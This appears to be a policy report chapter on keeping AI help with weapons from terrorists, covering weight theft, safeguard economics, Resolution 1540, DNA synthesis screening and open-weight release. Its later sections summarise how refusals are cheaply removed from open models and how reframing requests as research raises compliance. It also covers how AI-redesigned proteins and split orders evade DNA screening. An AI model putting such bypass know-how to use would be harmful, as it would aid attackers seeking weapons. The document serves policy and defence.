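Every other control on a closed model depends on keeping its weights secret, because a thief could run and alter a private copy.

Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including hacking, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They also proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

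| Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

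Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet stop an operation that a state made a top priority, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Most terrorist groups would fall within the three lowest levels of attacker capability. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid for a $10 million operation, but money alone would not have given it a hundred skilled hackers.

Anthropic adopted a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The security measures are designed to stop criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. If a thief could send out only 1 megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days. At a tenth of that speed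 it would take nearly four months, giving the company more time to notice the theft.

States are the most likely to steal a leading model, but they would have little reason to give it to terrorists. The greater danger is that the stolen copy later leaks, or that the state's own developers publish a model based on it.

### Why imperfect safeguards can stop small groups

A safeguard that an expert can defeat in a day may still stop most terrorist groups, because trying to defeat it uses some of their limited time and money, and a failed attempt may alert the police.

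Suppose each time a group seeks dangerous help from a monitored service, it has a chance *s* of getting the help unnoticed and a chance *d* of being caught. Otherwise it gets nothing and tries again. The chance that it gets the help before being caught is *s / (s + d)*. If *s* is 2% and *d* is 3%, that chance is 40%.

But making a weapon takes more than one answer. If the group needs five pieces of help and has to start again for each, its chance of getting all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Raising *d* to 8% lowers this to about 0.03%, even though the filters still let through as many requests as before. In the Active Site trial, novices could use AI over up to 39 laboratory sessions. Someone who needed that much help from a monitored service would give the company many chances to detect them.

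The example makes two assumptions that favour the safeguards. It treats each piece of help as a separate obstacle, but a group that finds one general way past the safeguards could reuse it for every question. Its chance of getting all five pieces would then be closer to 40% than to 1%. This is why developers pay outsiders to look for general bypasses, which the developers then try to close quickly. The example also assumes that detection ends the effort. If a company closes an account but never contacts the authorities, the group can try again with another identity or go to another company.

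Detection only inconveniences a well-resourced state, which can open many accounts under false names, lose most of them and continue. Such a state can also employ experts who need little help, steal a model or train its own. Controls on commercial services would therefore do little to stop a state's weapons programme.

A small group also has an easy alternative if it can download a capable model and run it privately, because then *d* is close to zero and the group can try as often as it likes.

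### What the law requires

Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, while only a few jurisdictions were making such practices legally required.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring safeguards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asks them to secure their model weights against non-state attackers and insiders. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

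California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with weapons. They must also describe how they secure unreleased weights and must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Giving the federal government early access to new models is voluntary.

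China regulates public AI services more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that discover illegal use to restrict or suspend the user, keep records and report it to the authorities. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they give little protection against someone who uses a Chinese model abroad.

None of these laws sets a minimum refusal rate for dangerous biological questions or requires companies to reserve advanced biological capabilities for vetted scientists. The California law, for example, lets each developer write its own plan, so a company could weaken its safeguards if it published and explained the change. Governments could add both requirements without limiting the size of any training run.

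## What can Resolution 1540 and controls on materials add?

Governments can control the materials and equipment that a weapon requires, whichever AI model an attacker uses. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to do so since 2004. The resolution doesn't mention AI, and the committee that oversees it cannot punish states that don't comply. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most promising controls for biological weapons. The United States strengthened its screening rules in November 2026, but they still don't cover every buyer.

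### What the resolution requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004. Council members feared that groups like al-Qaeda would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and two months earlier the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that existing treaties gave only partial protection because they had different members and provisions.

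The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on all UN members when it finds a threat to international peace. The resolution therefore binds even states that never joined the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. China and the United States both voted for it, so they accepted a shared duty to keep these weapons from terrorists long before they began to discuss AI.

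The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- States must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances the effort.
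- States must establish domestic controls to stop the weapons from spreading. They have to account for related materials, guard them, police their borders, and regulate exports and end users.

Criminal laws let the police act before an attack. Japanese law did not prohibit making sarin when Aum Shinrikyo produced it, and parliament banned it only after the 1995 subway attack. In the same year Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist, used a false letterhead to buy plague bacteria by post. Merely possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

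Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers companies and lone scientists as well as terrorist groups. It would also cover a researcher at a government laboratory who secretly grew a pathogen for private purposes.

Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology" that fall under a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list, and that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use one of the weapons or its means of delivery. The resolution contains no list of its own. It encourages states to draw up national lists but doesn't oblige them to, so neighbouring states may control different materials.

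States also have wide discretion over how strict to be. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures but defines neither word, and the Stimson Center notes that countries disagree about what is appropriate. The preamble adds that preventing proliferation should not hamper cooperation on technology for peaceful purposes. Access controls on AI make the same compromise between preventing misuse and allowing peaceful use.

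### The 1540 Committee

A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution. The Council created the committee for two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently in 2022, to 30 November 2032 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*). In 2011 the Council formally established a group of experts, initially eight, to help the committee.

States report to the committee on their laws and controls, and the committee matches states that want assistance with states that offer it. States can also ask for a peer review, in which they examine each other's controls. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held one in 2017.

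The committee's powers are otherwise weak. According to the Stimson Center, the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unless the state asks, and they cannot advise a government on which risks to tackle first. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for states, but the guide never appeared. The resolution contains no sanctions, and the Council could impose them on a negligent state only by passing another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

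This weakness is partly a result of early objections. India complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Other critics feared that the UN would use the resolution to justify sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*. A committee with stronger powers might not have won unanimous support.

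The figures on implementation are incomplete, and they measure reporting better than security. The Stimson Center counts 47 states that have submitted voluntary action plans, about a quarter of the UN's 193 members. In 2020, 123 states had named an official contact for the committee. A survey reached 105 of those contacts, but only 34 replied, and many of them had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role. The committee's 2016 review found that states had adopted more measures since 2011, but that many still had gaps in how they secured materials. UNODA's work to help states fill such gaps depends on voluntary contributions.

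### Does the resolution cover AI models?

Whether Resolution 1540 covers AI depends mainly on its definitions. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an AI system counts as a "means of delivery" only if it is autonomous and its makers designed it to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The resolution limits the term to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", so a chatbot that explains virology clearly does not qualify. Punzi also says the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, and considers this an important gap.

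The claim about dual-use technology is too broad. In Resolution 1540, the words "specially designed" apply only to means of delivery. Related materials qualify if someone "could" use them for a weapon, which is true of much ordinary laboratory equipment.

In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini argues that AI is neither a means of delivery nor a related material under Resolution 1540. AI does not disperse a chemical or biological agent, and states have always understood related materials to be things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. Nicolini adds that no state has treated AI systems as covered by the resolution, and concludes that only an amendment could extend it to them.

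Nicolini is probably right about current practice, but the resolution's wording could cover more. Its definition of related materials includes technology as well as physical goods, and it extends to items on national control lists, so a government could add model weights to its list. The US Commerce Department did this in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. While such a listing is in force, the weights arguably count as related materials if the model could help someone design a weapon. But the resolution doesn't specify whether one country's list creates duties for others, so a US listing might not bind China.

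The duty to prevent proliferation also extends beyond related materials. States must establish domestic controls against the spread of these weapons, "including" controls over related materials, which implies that other controls may be necessary too. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether this duty requires them to regulate AI services that give serious help with weapons, and the committee has no power to settle the matter.

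The Council has since raised related concerns but has not added a clear duty on AI. Punzi cites resolutions from 2016 and 2022 in which it expressed concern about non-state actors exploiting rapid advances in science and technology. At the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres expressed alarm about how AI might interact with nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

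### A company whose model helps with weapons

Suppose a company sells access to a model that could help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, and the company's home government wants to know what Resolution 1540 requires.

The ban on state support would rarely matter. A government would break it by giving terrorists access to the model, for instance through an intelligence agency, but allowing a company to do business does not normally count as supporting a terrorist who becomes its customer.

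Resolution 1540 requires the government to make it a crime for the customer to try to make the weapon, and for anyone to assist. If the company's managers knew what the customer was doing and kept serving him, they could be guilty too. If they did not know, their guilt would depend on national law, because the resolution does not define what an accomplice has to know. Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent, so a careless company might escape prosecution.

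If the government regards the model's weights as related materials, it must also make sure the company tracks copies, protects them from theft and checks who receives them abroad. Leading AI companies already do much of this voluntarily. If the government does not regard the weights this way, it has only the general duty to prevent proliferation, and it might decide that its existing laws on chemicals are enough. The Council also "calls upon" governments to inform industry about its obligations, but this is a request, whereas the binding paragraphs use the word "decides".

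Neither reading would require the government to limit the compute used to train the model, so the resolution is an example of how states can act against terrorist weapons without a cap. But such a duty can achieve little by itself, because the government would not have to meet any standard for refusals or filters. It could do almost nothing about the company and still report that it had complied.

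### Proposals to extend the resolution

Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines for applying the new provisions. Nicolini describes two ways to do something similar, but that study is mainly about armed drones and cyber weapons and deliberately excludes AI's help with chemical and biological weapons.

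The Council could amend the resolution's definitions to include AI, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, and widen the committee's mandate. This would build on duties that governments already understand, but Nicolini expects technologically advanced states to resist it. Alternatively, the Council could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini's version would require states to control access to the cloud computing that developers use for training, and would set standards for training models with military implications. These measures would limit AI development itself, but they fall short of a compute cap. Such a resolution could take years to negotiate, and either the United States or China could veto it.

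In a reply to Kyle Chan's essay, Zheng Lefeng makes a proposal that depends less on new law. China and the United States would work through the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse, and to connect AI policy with the UN's counterterrorism work. This seems more achievable than an amendment because both bodies already exist, but neither can impose binding duties as the Security Council can.

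*UNSCR 1540*, a paper by Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, responds to AI and other new technologies by calling for every state to carry out the existing resolution fully. This would probably do more good in most countries than new wording, because few host a company that trains leading models but nearly all have laboratories, ports and chemical suppliers. If a government cannot inspect its laboratories now, a further duty from the Security Council to inspect AI companies would not enable it to do so.

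### Chemicals, equipment and pathogens

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical, in this case a weapon. Many precursors for chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides or medicines, so governments regulate them without banning them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and precursors into three schedules with different restrictions. Member states must declare certain chemical plants, and international inspectors visit them.

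Several governments founded the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate export controls, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree to require export licences for items on common lists. The lists cover chemical weapons precursors, production equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, certain machines that make DNA, and some related technology and software. When one member refuses a licence for a listed item, it tells the others, so that the buyer cannot simply place the same order in another member country.

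The Group is informal, and its decisions do not bind even its members. Resolution 1540 partly makes up for this by requiring every state to have export controls and by defining related materials to include items covered by multilateral arrangements. But China and Russia are not members of the Group, and China has its own list of dual-use exports, so the controls on an item can depend on where the seller is.

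Export rules also don't cover purchases within one country, so domestic rules have to. The European Union has some of the stricter rules for explosives. Since 2021 it has barred most members of the public from buying certain precursors above set concentrations, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such checks can fail when a buyer has a plausible story. The Norwegian bomber whose chemical syntheses Brent and McKelvey cite set up a farming company to buy fertiliser.

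### How DNA screening works

Companies make synthetic DNA to order from a sequence, the string of letters that specifies the molecule, and mail it to the customer. Chan and colleagues describe synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule, whether a person or an AI model produced the design.

A careful supplier compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether that person has a legitimate use for the DNA. If an order matches a dangerous sequence, staff can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it.

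American policy on these checks has changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order in 2023 that made screening a condition of federal funding. The government published the detailed framework in April 2024. A new executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, according to the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to wait 18 months for the replacement. In the meantime, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

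### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

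- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

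NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Under the previous framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. A researcher who violates the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

These penalties work only on people who want federal money. A private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and a terrorist is much more likely to be one of these buyers than a federal grantee. Suppliers that serve both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also withdraw the policy, as the current one withdrew its predecessor's.

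Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private buyers. NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, and that authorises NIST to test screening software against sequences designed by AI. Major American synthesis companies support legislation that covers the whole market, partly because firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't.

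*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays what three American specialists told *Science* about the US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers it real progress that someone will verify the screening, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but notes that an attacker could order pieces too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but doesn't require it.

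### Rules in other countries

| Place | Main measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
| European Union | The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, which would require sellers to check customers and screen orders | Sellers in the EU market, once the act becomes law |
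| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021, which requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents | Buyers of listed items; the law itself contains no general duty to screen DNA orders |

An attacker could therefore try a supplier in a country with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could reduce this problem without a treaty. If suppliers everywhere had to screen to sell in the large US market, many would probably adopt screening for economic reasons. But the rules would give suppliers that never sell to Americans no reason to screen, and an attacker would look for those suppliers.

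Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, sets targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would always succeed, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that make those suppliers hard to identify.

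### Ways past the screening

Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but two proteins can do the same job with very different sequences. Chan and colleagues give the harmless example of an AI model that designed versions of the enzyme lysozyme. These worked about as well as natural ones, although some matched them at only 31% of positions. They also describe a study in which researchers used AI design tools to produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing software did not reliably detect. The researchers reported the problem privately, and updated software caught substantially more of the variants.

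Better AI models can therefore weaken a control that otherwise works whichever model the attacker has. Redesign is still not easy, because the altered protein might not work and an attacker would need laboratory tests to find out. Software that predicts what a sequence does, and not just what it resembles, would be harder to fool. It would also help because, as Chan and colleagues point out, research on pathogens keeps adding related sequences to the reference databases, which makes a close match less informative.

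An attacker might also split a sequence between several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Chan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers obtained unregulated fragments from multiple suppliers, and together the fragments corresponded to controlled agents. Suppliers could detect this by sharing information about their orders, but they must also protect customers' commercial secrets. Systems such as SecureDNA, which compares an order with a database of hazards without revealing the contents of either, could make suppliers and customers more willing to use shared checks.

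Better screening would not stop someone who doesn't need synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that there are many other ways to alter DNA. Some dangerous bacteria occur in nature, and the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters already had access to anthrax at work. Governments have to deal with these routes by securing laboratories and pathogen collections, as Resolution 1540 already requires.

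### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on biological weapons, offers limited help because, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. In force since 1975, it prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

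Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings-Tsinghua collection, writes that verification for the convention "has proven elusive" because biological laboratories are not large, distinctive sites like those that make other arms control easier. Nicolini reports that Washington plans to propose at the UN a verification system for biological and chemical weapons. President Trump had told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the convention with the help of AI.

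Verification would mainly help expose weapons programmes run by states, since inspectors would be unlikely to find a few people working in a rented room. The more serious problem for counterterrorism is that no international body checks whether governments enforce their own laws on laboratories and pathogens. The 1540 Committee cannot do this while it relies on what governments choose to report. Advocates of a compute cap can fairly reply that a data centre large enough to train a leading model is much easier to find than a small laboratory.

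### What controls on materials are worth

Resolution 1540 gives every government the same duties, but governments differ greatly in how well they carry them out. On the weakest-link account, attackers will look for the country with the loosest controls. A more careful government can still intercept a shipment after it leaves that country, but it has no comparable way to stop a file of model weights at the border. Border controls elsewhere will not help much if the attackers do all their work in the country with loose controls and start an epidemic there.

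Stronger controls on materials would reduce the value of a cap. In the earlier illustration, a cap added to access controls was worth $1 billion a year. If stronger controls on materials stopped half of the attacks that got past access controls, the cap would be worth $500 million a year. An attack would then have to do $120 trillion of damage, instead of $60 trillion, to justify a cap that cost $60 billion a year. The figure of one half is only an example, since nobody has measured how many attacks these controls would stop.

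Controls on materials matter most when access controls fail. If access controls removed none of the risk, the stronger controls on materials would raise the break-even damage from $12 trillion to $24 trillion. Both figures are below estimates of the damage from COVID-19, so a government that expected an attack as damaging as the pandemic could still have reason for a cap.

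## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the controls that keep the model from terrorists stop working. Filters, monitoring, identity checks and suspension depend on a company running the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it themselves. Refusals trained into the model remain, but other people can remove them cheaply. Controls on weapons materials still work as before. Safeguards on closed models also become less useful, because they deny a capability to terrorists only until an open-weight model matches it. On general tests, that has recently taken two to six months.

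### The controls one by one

| Control | With a closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Keeps the weights from thieves | Serves no purpose, since anyone can download the weights |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Decide who may use the service | Affect only people who choose a service that has them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Check every conversation | Absent from private copies |
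| Monitoring and suspension | Can expose a dangerous user and close the account | Absent from private copies |
| Trained refusals | Users can change them only through the company's own service, if at all | Stay in the weights, but users can remove them |
| Repair and withdrawal | The company can fix or withdraw the model for everyone | Users can keep the version they downloaded |
| Controls on materials | Apply whichever model the attacker used | Work as before |

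After a model's weights are published, many people still use it through a hosting company, which can filter requests and watch accounts just as the developer of a closed model does. Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model. But users can then pick the host with the fewest checks, or run a private copy, which a small group can query as often as it likes without any company noticing.

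Publication is also permanent. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a fix. If testers discover a new way past a published model's safeguards, people who don't want safeguards can keep using the unfixed version.

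Controls on materials are the main exception. Open models may help attackers get past DNA screening, but they are not yet reliable at it. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, on the ABC-Bench task of getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks. The test was entirely on computers, so it does not show that a real supplier would have accepted the orders.

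### How long trained refusals last

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 model to about 1% for less than $200. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the process can take minutes. Larger models are harder to alter, but researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, so an altered copy may give worse advice than the original.

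Some open models need little alteration before they can be misused. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models on cyberattack tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but it complied when testers asked again a few times. Other developers take more care. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER, the second-highest rate among the 13 open models that Reflection compared.

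In a pilot benchmark published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every prompt asked for help with terrorism or violent extremism, and the testers made one attempt at each, without trying to trick the model. The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, the models complied with 42% of requests, up from 17%.

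Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the sample. But two open models whose safety training other people had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. So a developer can publish a model that refuses about as reliably as a good closed one, but other people can then alter it so that it complies.

The pilot is limited evidence about weapons. It covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, many of which have nothing to do with biology or chemistry. Its sample of two altered models was also small.

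### OpenAI's worst-case test

A sensible test of an open model would therefore measure what it can do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Eric Wallace and colleagues report it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imitated an attacker with strong technical skills by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. They then compared it with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

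Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang adds that two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, performed comparably, and that the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

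OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of these results. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk, and even the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without substantially advancing it.

Few terrorist groups could train a model as skilfully as OpenAI's staff, so the test was cautious in that respect. But it measured the worst case as of August 2025, and the weights will remain available while training methods and data improve. The engineer who retrained a biological model used Claude Code, which was much less capable a year earlier. A published model can therefore become more dangerous after its release without any change by its developer.

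The result also indicates how far open models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within four months an open model nearly matched it on this biological task.

### What governments tested before the release of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had put the model online a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment covered only cyberattacks, so it cannot show whether publishing the weights would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

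The evaluators found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. They asked it to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. They also tested it on 41 software flaws, and it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of them, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

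Moonshot's model was still the strongest open model the two agencies had tested on these tasks. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, although the network had no active defenders and the evaluators had given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out attacks. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own equipment, TechInformed reports.

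The assessment shows that governments can test an open model quickly before its weights are published, at least if the developer offers it as a service first. But neither agency could prevent the release, and four days would have left little time to act on a bad result. Evidence on biology came later, in November, when Reflection, a competitor, published its own tests of Kimi K3. The model answered 60% of questions correctly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons. A score of 31% on this test is enough to beat the median expert.

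### How far open models are behind

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general capability and dates each open model by the day its weights became public. The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same score.

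Open models' lag grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no open model had overtaken it. Averages smooth out such jumps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag seems to be longer for cyberattack capabilities. AISI put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October.

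| What the researchers measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| General capability, best American open model (Ergo) | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| General capability, average for early 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyberattack, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
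| Cyberattack, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

All of these comparisons are between published models. AI companies may have had closed models with the same abilities for months before releasing them, so the full lag behind the most advanced systems is probably longer.

None of these measures covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The available biology scores suggest that open models are not far behind in that field either. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored above the expert benchmark on the pathogen test, at 48.3% to 61%. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, scored 43.8% on an earlier version that included images. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, but open models have very likely passed the level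 that alarmed biosecurity specialists in 2025.

### One example with the current lag

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and on 3 December it led the index Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, took 64 days to match Fable 5.2's predecessor. Suppose Fable 5.2 can give an attacker serious biological help, which its safeguards mostly block, and an open model also matches it in 64 days. That model would arrive on 12 January 2027. From that day, an attacker could get the same help from a private copy, however good Anthropic's safeguards were.

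The earlier calculation assumed that access controls remove 80% of a risk worth $10 billion a year, leaving $2 billion. If they work that well until an open model catches up and remove nothing afterwards, their average effect over the first year depends on the lag:

| Lag | Open model catches up | Share of the year's risk that access controls remove | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | January 2027 | 14% | $8.6 billion |
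| 4 months | March 2027 | 27% | $7.3 billion |
| 6.5 months | May 2027 | 43% | $5.7 billion |
| No open model catches up | Never | 80% | $2 billion |

With a lag of 64 days, a cap costing $60 billion a year would break even at about $14 trillion in damage instead of $60 trillion. The lower figure is well below the estimates for COVID-19. This still assumes that a cap removes half of the remaining risk. That assumption is harder to defend for open models than for closed ones, because copies that people have already downloaded would stay in use under a cap.

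The example is also pessimistic because some attackers would keep using monitored services out of convenience or ignorance. If half of all attackers did, access controls would still remove 47% of the risk over the year, leaving $5.3 billion. Controls on materials would reduce the remaining risk, as they do for closed models.

Even a short delay has some value. AISI describes the lag in cyberattack capability as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Two months is enough to repair a lot of software, but it is much less useful against an epidemic, because preparing to vaccinate most of the world quickly would take years.

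### Running a large model

Few lone attackers have the money or the skill to run a model as large as Kimi K3, even after its weights are published. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored compactly, at half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need at least 18 of them just to hold the model, at a cost of roughly $560,000 in 2025 prices. The attacker would also need to know how to make the chips work together.

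These barriers are lower than they look. Renting 18 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $54 an hour, which even a small group could afford for a few weeks. A company that rents out chips may check who is paying, but it does not normally read the output of a customer's model. Smaller models need fewer chips. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, would fit on four H100s, well below the 16 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

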